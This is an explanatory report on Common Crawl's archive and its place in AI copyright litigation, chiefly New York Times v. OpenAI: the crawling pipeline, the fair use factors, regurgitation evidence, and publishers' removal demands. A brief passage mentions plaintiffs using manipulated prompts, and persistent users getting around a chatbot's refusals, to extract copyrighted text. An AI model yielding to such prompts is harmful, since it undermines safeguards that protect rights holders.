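# Common Crawl in AI copyright disputes: New York Times v. OpenAI and beyond

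## How web pages pass through Common Crawl into AI models

Common Crawl is an American nonprofit foundation that copies web pages in bulk and publishes the copies for free. The technology entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 so that people outside the big search companies could work with a copy of the web. Few people other than researchers had heard of it until companies began to build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and needed enormous amounts of text. Much of the text they used belongs to newspapers, authors and music publishers who never agreed to its use. Many of these owners have sued the companies, and some publishers have come to oppose Common Crawl as well.

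Common Crawl (2024) told a UK government consultation that its archive held more than 250 billion pages. It also estimated that 70–90% of the tokens (words or parts of words) used to train nearly all large language models come from the archive. That estimate needs some caution because Common Crawl did not explain how it reached the figure and was asking for a favourable copyright law at the time. But even half that share would make the archive one of the main routes by which published writing reaches AI models.

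The legal disputes depend on who copied what, and at which stage. This is easiest to see by following one news article from the newspaper's web server to a chatbot's answer.

### From the newspaper's server to the archive

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, first requests the article's web page much as a browser does and saves the response. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the foundation's software picks candidate pages from a database, sorts them by website and distributes them among its servers. CCBot may have found the article through a link on another site or through a list of pages that the newspaper provides for crawlers. It does not normally copy whole websites. The foundation calls the archive a sample of the web, so a newspaper's presence there does not prove that any particular article is included.

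Before it requests the article, CCBot checks the site's robots.txt, a text file in which the owner lists the pages that named crawlers may not visit. An owner can keep CCBot out of an entire site with two lines, one that names the crawler and one that disallows every page. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, reproduces part of the health website Healthline's file, which has separate entries for CCBot, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. A publisher needs all of these entries because if it blocked only GPTBot, CCBot could still copy its pages, and OpenAI could download those copies from the archive like anyone else.

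Robots.txt has other limits. It works only if the crawler obeys it, since the server will still send pages to a program that ignores the file. Common Crawl says CCBot strictly obeys robots.txt and does not bypass paywalls, but publishers dispute its record on paywalls and on removing old material. A new entry in the file also affects only later visits and does not remove copies from crawls that Common Crawl has already published. Common Crawl told the UK government that it should not have to search websites' terms of service for refusals, so if a newspaper forbids copying only in its terms, CCBot will probably still copy its articles.

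Suppose that nothing in robots.txt stands in the way. CCBot requests the article, the newspaper's server sends it, and Common Crawl writes the reply into a WARC file. WARC, short for Web ARChive, is the standard format for storing web pages, and the foundation has used it since 2013. A sample record that Common Crawl published opens with the server's technical details, such as the date and the length of the page, and continues with the page's HTML, the code that contains its text and layout. The archive therefore holds the article itself, where a simple index would hold only its address and perhaps a few keywords. (The foundation cuts off very large files, but at five mebibytes the limit is far above the length of a normal article.)

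Common Crawl then makes a second copy of each page's body text, without code or images, and stores it in WET files, according to its *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024). These files are convenient for anyone who wants only text, including people who train language models.

In one two-week crawl, described by Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, CCBot collected 2.14 billion pages. The foundation packed them into 100,000 WARC files, each holding about 21,400 pages and taking up a little under a gigabyte after compression. CCBot had visited all but 0.7 billion of the addresses in earlier crawls, so an article that stays online for years can be archived many times.

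Common Crawl then publishes the files on Amazon's storage service, where anyone can download them in bulk. In 2026 it also began offering part of the archive through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to Common Crawl's *Blog*. Before publication, the foundation has only made copies for its own collection. Once it distributes them, it has little control over what others do with them.

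### From the archive to a model

A model developer downloads some or all of the files and now has its own copy of the article. It can use the ready-made WET text or extract the text from the WARC files with its own software. Either way, the raw text is full of menus, cookie notices, spam and duplicate pages. A model trained on it would learn to produce similar text, so developers filter it first.

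The best-known filtered dataset is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Researchers at Google made it in 2019 from a single month's crawl to train a language model called T5. Their filtering rules were fairly crude. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, which removed most menus and buttons, and discarded any page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms. When the same three consecutive sentences appeared more than once, they kept only one copy. None of the rules concerned who owned the text or whether the owner had agreed to its use. If anything, rules like these favour news articles, because edited stories in full sentences pass the filters more easily than most text on the web.

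In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, found that websites' terms of service restricted the use of 45% of C4. The group assessed the terms in force by then, and some sites had tightened theirs after Google collected the text. The figure therefore shows that a dataset can remain after websites withdraw the permissions that existed when it was made, but not that Google ignored restrictions on 45% of the text in 2019.

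The makers of filtered datasets often publish them, so a developer that trains on C4, or on a later collection such as FineWeb or RedPajama, may never download anything from Common Crawl itself. Plaintiffs then have to trace the text back through these extra layers. *Adobe Faces Another Suit Over Alleged AI Training Piracy* (Atkins, 2026) describes a proposed class action in which authors accuse Adobe of training its SlimLM models on books in the RedPajama and Common Crawl datasets. The music publisher Reservoir alleges that Anthropic obtained song lyrics through Common Crawl, Books3 and The Pile, according to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026). The Pile is a bundle of datasets that includes both Books3, a collection of pirated books, and text taken from Common Crawl, so the same lyrics could have arrived by more than one path.

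In the next step, training, software splits the article into tokens, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. By the end, the developer may have stored the article as a download, as extracted text, as part of a filtered dataset and as a string of tokens.

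Whether the finished weights are another copy is disputed. In its complaint in *Cognella Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2026), the academic publisher Cognella alleges that Anthropic embedded "near-verbatim copies" of its works in the weights of the Claude models. Common Crawl holds that language models are neither databases nor copies of their training data. Neither position seems right for every work. Models can reproduce some texts at length, usually ones that appeared often in the training data, but can produce nothing close to the wording of most others.

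Finally, when someone asks the chatbot a question, the model generates its answer token by token from its weights, without looking anything up in the archive. Many chatbots can also search the live web, but an article they find that way has not come through Common Crawl. Most answers share only facts or common phrases with any one article. Sometimes, though, the model reproduces passages from its training text word for word, which is called regurgitation. This is the only point in the chain where a member of the public may read the newspaper's own sentences. Common Crawl accepts that copyright may apply when an output conveys protected expression to the public.

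### The law that applies to each copy

US copyright law gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights, two of which matter most here. The right of reproduction covers making copies, and the right of distribution covers passing copies to the public, whether free or sold. Neither right extends to facts, so anyone may restate the facts the article reported in their own words. The rights apply to the article's path roughly as follows.

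| Copy or transfer | Who makes it | Right at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The page in a WARC file and its text in a WET file | Common Crawl | Reproduction |
| The files offered for download | Common Crawl | Distribution |
| The downloaded, extracted and filtered text | The model developer, or a separate dataset maker | Reproduction, and distribution if the maker publishes the dataset |
| The model's weights, if they contain the text | The model developer | Reproduction (disputed) |
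| An answer that repeats the article | The developer's model, at a user's prompt | Reproduction, and possibly distribution |

An entry in the right-hand column does not mean that anyone has broken the law. A defendant can plead fair use, the American defence that permits some copying without permission. Whether it covers AI training is the central question in the US lawsuits, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) puts it. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

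1. The purpose of the use counts for the defendant if the copy serves a new end, and against it if the copy stands in for the original, especially for profit.
2. The nature of the work matters because judges allow more copying from factual writing than from novels or songs.
3. The amount taken usually counts against someone who copies the whole work, unless the purpose requires it.
4. The effect on the market counts against copying that costs the owner sales or licence fees.

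No single factor is decisive, and judges weigh the factors separately for each use. A nonprofit that stores an article for research and a company that trains a commercial chatbot on it copy the same words for different purposes, so one could win and the other lose. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties in the combined cases against OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide the question for developers by summary judgment, a ruling without trial. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers argue that unlicensed copying has produced rivals to their products.

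The European Union has no general defence of this kind. It relies on written exceptions for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns. Copyright owners can opt out of the broader exception.

### Who has been sued

So far, copyright owners have sued almost only AI developers. ChatGPTiseatingtheworld's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a running map of the American litigation, listed 139 suits by the end of August 2026. The defendants include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and Apple. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) reports eight more suits in November.

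No known suit names Common Crawl as a defendant. Its absence from the map's case names is only partial evidence of this, because a case name often omits every defendant after the first. In early 2024, Law360's *AI Models Link to Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question* noted that several plaintiffs, including the New York Times, had described Common Crawl in their complaints against AI developers. These plaintiffs treated it as the source of the text and sought a remedy from the developers that used the text.

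Common Crawl told the UK government that any opt-out from AI training should bind the developer that uses the data, and that the law should protect crawling and archiving. This is partly reasonable, since the foundation cannot know what each person who downloads a file will do with it. But it assumes that the archive's own copies are lawful, which publishers no longer accept. In June 2026, Digital Content Next, a trade body for American digital publishers, sent the foundation a cease-and-desist letter (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Such a letter does not start a court case, but it often precedes one.

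There are signs that publishers are now willing to sue suppliers of text, too. By early November the New York Times and a group of regional newspapers had sued Brave Software, which makes a web browser and a search engine. They accuse it of being a "dealer" that scrapes news and sells it to AI companies, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. The comparison with Common Crawl is limited, since the foundation charges nothing.

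In a closer case in Germany, a plaintiff sued LAION, a nonprofit that compiles datasets for AI training and gives them away. An appeal court ruled for LAION under the European text and data mining exceptions, and the plaintiff has taken the case to the Federal Supreme Court, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI and Copyright Case Tracker*. In an American court, Common Crawl could not use those exceptions and would have to rely on fair use.

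## The New York Times' case against OpenAI and similar suits

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a federal court in Manhattan on 27 December 2023, after months of licensing talks failed. Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion in OpenAI and ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. The newspaper objected to several kinds of copying, but Common Crawl matters mainly to one of them, the collection of text for GPT-3 and its successors. OpenAI later developed ChatGPT from GPT-3, a 2020 model.

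### The Times' figures

The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) states that Common Crawl made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix, more than any other dataset. By the newspaper's count, the archive held more than 66 million records of Times content, at least 16 million of them unique, so it had about four copies of the average page. The complaint also lists nytimes.com as the largest proprietary source in a filtered English dataset from a 2019 crawl, with 100 million tokens, behind only Wikipedia and a database of US patents overall.

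That dataset was C4. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) reports that C4 contains about 156 billion tokens, so the Times' 100 million tokens made up roughly 0.06% of it. The Times could still rank third because C4 draws on millions of websites, none of which supplies much of the text.

The ranking is also only indirect evidence about OpenAI, since C4 was Google's dataset. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes a separate selection from 41 monthly crawls. OpenAI's researchers kept pages that resembled text they already considered good, which may have given newspapers a larger share than they had in C4.

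The Times took the 60% from the same paper, which lists the whole mix:

| Dataset | Tokens available | Share of training mix | Average passes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in all. Sixty per cent of that is 180 billion, less than half of what OpenAI had kept from Common Crawl, so most of the filtered text never entered training. WebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, was far smaller, but OpenAI ran the model through it about three times. (The table's other figures imply 3.5 passes, not 2.9.)

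Common Crawl may not have been the main route by which Times articles reached GPT-3. The Times counted 209,707 of its URLs in a public re-creation of WebText2, or 1.23% of the sources listed. If that share also holds for tokens, WebText2 contributed about 700 or 800 million tokens of Times text to the training run. Common Crawl contributed only about 115 million if OpenAI's selection from it resembled C4. Both estimates are rough because the assumptions behind them could be well off.

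These percentages don't settle whether OpenAI infringed. The legal question is how much of an article a defendant copied, so a complete article counts as a full copy regardless of the size of the dataset that contains it.

### What the judge left in the case

Ruling on the companies' motions to dismiss in April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the "hot news" claims, which treat copying fresh news as unfair competition, and some claims about missing copyright notices, but let the central copying claims proceed (Southern District of New York, 2025). He dismissed further claims in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, but has not yet ruled on fair use.

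By then the court had combined the Times' suit with suits by four other news plaintiffs: the publishers of the New York Daily News and its sister papers, the magazine and website owner Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, and The Intercept. On 4 September 2026 the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft moved for summary judgment. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, but their own experts place only 6.3 million of these in the training data. OpenAI argues that the publishers have no evidence that the other 4.5 million were copied.

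The Times and the Daily News group compare each article with the text the companies held to show that it was in the data. They first remove quotations, since two newspapers may quote the same speech. They ask for judgment only where at least 80% of the article's three-word sequences appear in the companies' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. An article that an editor later revised can still pass this test, but one that only covers the same event should fail. The publishers leave the works below the threshold to a jury.

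OpenAI acknowledges in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that it trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl and that some of the pages contained news articles. It calls the archive a "publicly available index", though the archive holds full pages.

The publishers treat OpenAI's acquisition of the text as an infringement separate from training. They say they never authorised Common Crawl's copies, and they point to its terms of use, in which the foundation tells users to respect the terms of the original websites. They also object to a second source, the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of more than 1.8 million articles published between 1987 and 2007. OpenAI obtained it under a licence limited to non-commercial language research and education. The claim about the corpus looks easier to prove, because the limit is in the corpus's own licence.

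The two California rulings on AI training from June 2025 differ on how to treat the acquisition of training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books but had no fair use defence for the pirated copies it kept in a permanent library. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria saw Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as a step towards training and judged them in light of that purpose. Common Crawl is a less suspect source than a pirate library, because the newspapers' own servers sent CCBot the pages. If Judge Stein follows Alsup, he would still have to decide whether an unauthorised archive of public web pages is comparable to a library of pirated books.

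### The purpose of training

On the first fair use factor, OpenAI argues that reporters write articles to engage readers, while it copied them to extract language patterns and facts about the world. Alsup and Chhabria both accepted this kind of argument for books and called training highly transformative, meaning that the use has a new purpose or character. But their rulings do not bind a New York judge. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the Times wants Stein to rely on the Supreme Court and on the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above him.

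The closest Second Circuit precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Google Books case of 2015. Google had scanned millions of library books without their authors' permission so that people could search them and see short snippets. The court held that this was fair use because the search tool needed complete copies and showed the public very little of them. OpenAI can argue that training also requires complete copies and that its models show the public little of them. But a chatbot can answer a question so fully that the user has no reason to look for the original article, whereas Google's tool helped people find books.

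PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the publishers' October brief, in which they argue that the companies copied news to deliver news. They also cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a picture by a photographer who also sold such pictures to magazines, so the foundation needed a good reason for using her work, and the court found none. According to the publishers, OpenAI has no such reason either, because the defendants' own experts admit that the models could have learned to generalise without news.

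This argument makes clever use of the tiny percentages, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 complaint, in which the Times called its articles especially valuable for training. A chatbot that writes computer code and translates letters also clearly does more than deliver news. This factor probably favors OpenAI for training.

The US government agrees with OpenAI. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States*, dated 1 September 2026, calls training "extraordinarily transformative" and warns that licence fees would shut out all but the largest technology companies. It also argues that a judge must assess each use separately, so an occasional copied passage in a chatbot's answer cannot make the earlier training unlawful.

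Judge Stein does not have to follow the government, and the government's reasoning could even help the publishers' claims about acquisition. If every use needs its own defence, then downloading and storing the archive needs one too, and the Department expressly limited its argument to the training stage.

The second factor, the nature of the work, also leans towards OpenAI because news is largely factual. OpenAI's examples include the sports results of 13 July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, which are easy cases for its argument. The 10.8 million works also include investigative features, which contain far more original expression than a list of scores.

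### How much text comes back out

On the third factor, OpenAI concedes that it may have copied entire articles and asks the judge to consider how much of them reaches the public. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 instances of regurgitation, about one in every 830,000 conversations. The publishers' experts reported rates no higher than this. The longest passages OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words long. At one in 830,000, a billion conversations would still contain about 1,200 copied passages, but few readers would cancel a subscription because of passages this short.

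People can extract more text when they try. The Times attached scores of examples to its complaint, some several paragraphs long. OpenAI says the newspaper used manipulated prompts to get them. The publishers' experts later sent more than 250 million prompts, some to models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot access. They recovered text from fewer than 2.6% of the works tested and, on average, less than 4.4% of each work in that group.

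OpenAI compares this with Google Books, where the plaintiffs lost even though their researchers had pieced together 16% of a book from snippets. The comparison is fair and may understate OpenAI's position, since 4.4% of an 800-word article is about 35 words. But 4.4% is an average, and a few articles may have been reproduced almost in full. Google also had firmer control over what people saw, because it permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in ten. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copied text, but a persistent user can sometimes get around that.

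Ordinary conversations show what copies the public receives, and OpenAI's evidence on that point is strong. Forced extraction is better evidence of whether the model's weights contain a copy of an article at all, and a few long passages could establish this for the articles they come from.

### Harm to the publishers' market

The publishers' best chance is the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work. Meta won *Kadrey* largely because the plaintiffs had produced almost no evidence of lost sales, and the Times says it can produce stronger evidence.

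Some of the evidence in the Times' case comes from OpenAI's and Microsoft's own files. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) quotes a message in which Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that the company's products "are largely substitutive, period". Microsoft recorded click-through rates to the Times' and Daily News' sites that were 83–93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search. Because Copilot can draw on live search results, this difference is weak evidence of harm from training on archived pages.

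In Google Books, the Second Circuit accepted that a snippet might lose an author a sale, for instance when a searcher wanted only a date. It held that such a loss generally does not count as harm, because copyright does not protect facts. Many people who ask ChatGPT about the news also want only facts. The publishers therefore need to show that the chatbot replaces their wording, which is hard to do with 24 passages, or persuade the court to recognise a broader kind of harm.

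OpenAI's evidence that no harm occurred is suggestive but incomplete. Its economist, Avi Goldfarb, examined individual users and found that taking up ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI adds that the Times has more revenue and subscribers than ever, but the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. The publishers criticise Goldfarb's study but, by OpenAI's account, have offered no analysis of traffic data themselves. They reply that the burden of proof is on the companies. In October 2026 the plaintiffs had to withdraw a study after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

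The broader theory, market dilution, comes from Chhabria's opinion in *Kadrey*. He suggested that a model could damage the market for human writing by flooding it with competing text, even if none of that text copied anyone. The publishers calculate that a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 to generate through OpenAI's paid service, or less than a cent each, according to PPC Land. The Department of Justice rejects the theory outright. Its lawyers point out that Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, and that nobody thinks she owed him money for her own books. The US Copyright Office, however, had appeared to endorse dilution in a May 2025 report.

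Dilution is economically plausible, since cheap articles compete for readers and advertising, but it is legally untested. Chhabria did not need it to decide his case, and he said it had never made a difference in an earlier one. The age of the material is a further problem, because the Times published two-thirds of its asserted works before 1981. Machine-written news in 2026 does little to the market for a 1975 city council report. It could do a great deal of damage to the market for next year's reporting, but that reporting was not in GPT-3's training data.

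The publishers also claim lost licence fees. AI companies now pay for news, and OpenAI has agreements with more than 20 publications. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this type of claim, partly because it is circular, since a fee is lost only if the law already required the developer to pay it. The Second Circuit has been more receptive. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), it counted lost fees against an oil company that photocopied journal articles for its scientists, because a working market for such licences existed. It has since refused to count them where the use was transformative, so the licensing argument may depend on who wins the first factor. The Department of Justice adds that many news deals cover live or paywalled material, which is a different product from old pages in a public archive.

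### The wait for a ruling

Both sides filed their opposition papers on 23 October. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI again relied on the 24 passages and its claim that training is transformative. Final replies were due on 6 November, with no hearing date set, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). A few days before that deadline, Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) described the publishers as still waiting for a decision. No ruling was known by early December.

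The Second Circuit has revived a related suit against OpenAI by the news site Raw Story, the site reported on 4 December (Raw Story, 2026). A district judge had dismissed the suit in 2024 because the site had not shown a concrete injury. Raw Story alleges that OpenAI removed titles, authors' names and other copyright information when it extracted plain text from web pages. By the site's account, the appeals judges accepted that this extraction involved unauthorised reproduction, a long-recognised kind of injury, and allowed an amended complaint. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. More publishers may now try this claim, because every developer that works from Common Crawl's WARC files has to extract the text from them.

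### Song lyrics and books

Music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic in 2023 and named Common Crawl as one source of the lyrics in Claude's training data, as Reservoir did later. A developer's use of lyrics is harder to defend than its use of news because lyrics are creative works and a song is short enough for a model to repeat in full. People also ask for lyrics by title, but few ask a chatbot to recite an old newspaper article.

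The music publishers usually do not run the websites that CCBot copied, either. A lyrics site may have a licence to display the words, but the songwriter has no say in its robots.txt file, which the site's owner writes. In March 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World described *Concord* as the only case likely to produce a fair use ruling that year, with a hearing scheduled for 15 July. OpenAI's September brief cites *Bartz* and *Kadrey* on training but nothing from *Concord*.

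The original source of the books may matter in the authors' suit against Adobe over the RedPajama dataset. Publishers seldom put whole books on open web pages, so a complete novel in a web crawl often comes from someone who posted it without permission. If so, the books would be more like the pirated library in *Bartz* than like the Times' articles. Adobe could answer that others compiled the dataset, but this would not be a full defence, because a company can infringe copyright without knowing it. A court may reduce the damages if the company had no reason to know it was infringing.

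## Publishers' demands on Common Crawl, and whether its archive is fair use

In July 2023, before it sued OpenAI, the Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles from the archive. That November, a Times spokesperson told Business Insider that the foundation had done so. The Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for Danish copyright owners, made a similar request in July 2024. Five months later, Common Crawl's lawyer replied that about half of the material had been removed. According to PPC Land, other publishers were told that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete.

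On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found many Times and Danish articles still in the archive. Judging by file logs, nobody had changed any archived content since 2016, so it is unclear what the percentages measured. Common Crawl's public search tool returned "no captures" for publishers whose pages were still in the files, so a publisher that looked itself up could easily have concluded that its articles were gone. Reisner also wrote that the foundation had "opened a back door" to paywalled journalism for AI companies, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl*.

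Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* and denied lying to publishers or scraping behind paywalls. He explained that the archive's files are "immutable", so the foundation cannot edit them after publication without breaking them. Instead, it leaves the publishers' web addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools.

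Skrenta thereby conceded most of what Reisner had reported about deletion. Hiding an address also does little to prevent AI training, because a developer that downloads the archive in bulk does not need to look up individual pages.

### How paywalled articles get in, and why they stay

Skrenta and Reisner can both be right about paywalls. Many news sites send the whole article to every visitor, along with a script that hides the text from non-subscribers. CCBot saves what the server sends but doesn't run the script, so it gets the full article without logging in.

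Publishers tolerate this leak partly because they want search engines to read and rank their articles. They could check for a subscription on the server before sending the text, but they would then have to exempt the search crawlers they want. Some other articles were free when CCBot copied them and went behind a paywall later, as Common Crawl pointed out to the UK government.

Deleting an article is laborious. A WARC file holds thousands of pages in a row, and a separate index records where each one starts. Removing one page shifts all the pages after it, so Common Crawl would have to write a new file, correct the index and then repeat the job for the WET copy. Archivists treat the files as "immutable" more by convention than because they physically can't be changed.

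Removing a newspaper's records is still a big job. If the Times' 66 million records were spread evenly over a hundred crawls of 100,000 files each, every file would hold six or seven of them, and Common Crawl would have to rewrite the whole archive to remove them. The records are probably more clustered, so fewer files would need rewriting. Common Crawl could also handle every outstanding request in a single pass, which makes years of delay harder to excuse.

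Even if Common Crawl deleted publishers' articles completely, that would not remove them from the copies developers have already downloaded or from filtered datasets such as C4. Deletion would mainly protect publishers from developers who have not yet collected the data.

### The letters of 2026

The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for American newspapers and magazines, wrote to Skrenta on 29 April 2026, asking Common Crawl to delete publishers' content on request, forbid AI uses in its terms and enforce that ban. Twenty publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, used the letter to opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The Alliance wrote in its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years for Common Crawl to act on removal requests.

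Much of the letter concerns the opt-out registry, a public list of publishers that have sent Common Crawl legal requests. Common Crawl (2025) launched it to alert users of the archive to these requests. The Alliance objected that the registry is one of 27 sections listed at the bottom of the home page and that there is no instruction there not to use the listed publishers' articles. Common Crawl's rules do not prohibit developers from training on the sites in the registry.

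The Alliance also quoted the foundation's terms of use, which require anyone who uses the archive to cover Common Crawl's costs if a copyright owner sues over that use. The clause expressly mentions training AI systems, and the Alliance considers it an invitation. It reads more like ordinary legal caution, but it does show that the foundation expected both AI training and copyright claims.

In a cease-and-desist letter that Digital Applied (2026) dates to 3 June, the trade body Digital Content Next told Common Crawl to stop copying, keeping and sharing its members' protected content, and accused it of having "flagrantly infringed" their copyrights. Tobitt reports that the group's lawyers are also considering claims of fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation, because Common Crawl allegedly confirmed removals and later said they were too costly. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

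A misrepresentation claim would not depend on fair use. Publishers would have to show that the foundation made false statements, that they relied on those statements, and that they were harmed as a result. Harm may be the hardest to prove, since a publisher would need to explain what it would have done differently had it known the truth.

### Whether the archive's own copying is fair use

No court has ruled on this, and Common Crawl has some good arguments. It is a nonprofit and charges nothing for the files. By its own count, researchers have cited the archive in more than 10,000 papers, on subjects as far apart as machine translation and public health. It preserves pages that later change or vanish. Shared crawling also spares websites some traffic, because one visit from CCBot can serve thousands of researchers who might otherwise each send a crawler. (This saving matters less now that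 the big AI companies run crawlers of their own.)

On the other side, Common Crawl copies whole articles and gives them to anyone, including companies that could afford to pay. It has also helped those companies directly. PPC Land reports that Common Crawl's staff have co-written papers on preparing training data and that the organization hosts several training datasets, including one for Nvidia.

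In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* suggested that Common Crawl require AI developers to disclose their use of the archive. Skrenta told Reisner that policing users was not Common Crawl's job: "We're just a bunch of dusty bookshelves." That description leaves out Common Crawl's work advising Nvidia.

Publishers also point to the foundation's donors. OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each in 2023. The News Media Alliance calculated from the foundation's tax filing for 2024 that more than 60% of donated money came from donors with close ties to AI companies or data brokers. Skrenta said that donors have no control over the archive and called the AI companies' gifts a small fraction of the foundation's operating needs. That description is hard to reconcile with the Alliance's figure unless the foundation paid most of its bills from savings or from money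 that the Alliance did not count.

The donations probably matter less to fair use than publishers suggest. OpenAI could have downloaded the archive without donating, so its gift was hardly payment for access. The gift is better evidence that the foundation knew who was using its archive.

The most helpful precedent for Common Crawl is *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2014. HathiTrust is a digital library of books that Google had scanned for universities. The court held that copying whole books to make them searchable was fair use. But most users who searched for a word could see only the page numbers where it appeared, not the text, whereas Common Crawl provides the text itself. The court also left open whether preservation alone would justify the copying. An archive that let researchers run programs on its own servers and take away only the results would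 be much closer to HathiTrust.

*Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024) is less favorable to Common Crawl. The Internet Archive, also a nonprofit, scanned printed books and lent the scans online, normally lending no more copies at once than it had printed copies in storage. The Second Circuit accepted that this was non-commercial but still ruled against the Internet Archive, because the scans substituted for the publishers' ebooks. Common Crawl therefore cannot rely on being a nonprofit, and it doesn't limit the number of copies. However, the cases differ because people borrowed the Internet Archive's scans to read them, while hardly anyone reads the news by unpacking Common Crawl's one-gigabyte WARC files.

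Judge Alsup's objection to Anthropic's permanent library in *Bartz* could also apply to Common Crawl, which keeps pages for purposes it cannot know in advance. The comparison is limited, however, because Anthropic's library consisted of pirated books. Alsup let Anthropic scan and keep books it had bought, partly because each scan replaced a paper copy and stayed inside the company. That part of the ruling doesn't help Common Crawl much, since Common Crawl offers its copies to everyone.

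Common Crawl's fair use defence depends heavily on how the case against OpenAI is decided. If training is fair use, developers owe publishers no fee for it, so the free archive has not deprived publishers of that income. If training requires a licence, Common Crawl has been giving away something that publishers could sell. In that case, a court might still accept the crawling and some controlled research access but reject the unrestricted distribution of whole news articles, which is the hardest part for the foundation to defend.

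Publishers might not collect much even if they won. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, so damages for 100,000 registered articles would be at least $75 million, which the foundation could hardly pay. Under the Copyright Act, courts must also waive these damages if a nonprofit library or archive had reasonable grounds to believe that its copying was fair use. The waiver covers reproduction but does not mention distribution, and it is unclear whether a web crawl counts as an archive. Publishers may benefit more from an order to delete the files than from damages.

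### Whether silence counts as permission

Digital Content Next's lawyers wrote, "Copyright law is not an opt-out regime." This is correct as a starting point. A newspaper automatically owns the copyright in its articles, and it doesn't lose it by failing to block crawlers in robots.txt. But American judges can sometimes infer a licence from how an owner behaves.

In *Field v. Google* (2006), Blake Field sued Google for storing web pages containing his writing and showing the stored copies to users. When he put the pages online, he knew Google would do this unless he added a tag refusing it, and he left the tag out. A federal court in Nevada held that he had given Google an implied licence, and that Google's use was fair in any case.

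Judge Denise Cote in Manhattan rejected a similar argument in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013). Meltwater copied news sites and sold excerpts to business clients, and it argued that websites carrying AP stories could have used robots.txt to refuse. Cote answered that an implied licence requires an understanding between the two sides. She reasoned that treating a missing robots.txt entry as consent would give every crawler a licence for every purpose and make the owner responsible for preventing the copying.

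*Meltwater* looks like the better guide for newspapers. Field knew exactly what Google would do, while few editors had heard of CCBot ten years ago. Many had by 2023, so silence since then is somewhat stronger evidence of permission. But most of the publishers now complaining have not been silent. PPC Land reported in 2025 that the thousand most popular websites blocked CCBot more often than any other scraper. An owner can also usually withdraw permission that nobody paid for, and a removal request does that fairly clearly. The implied-licence argument is therefore weakest for articles that Common Crawl keeps distributing after the publisher has asked it to stop.

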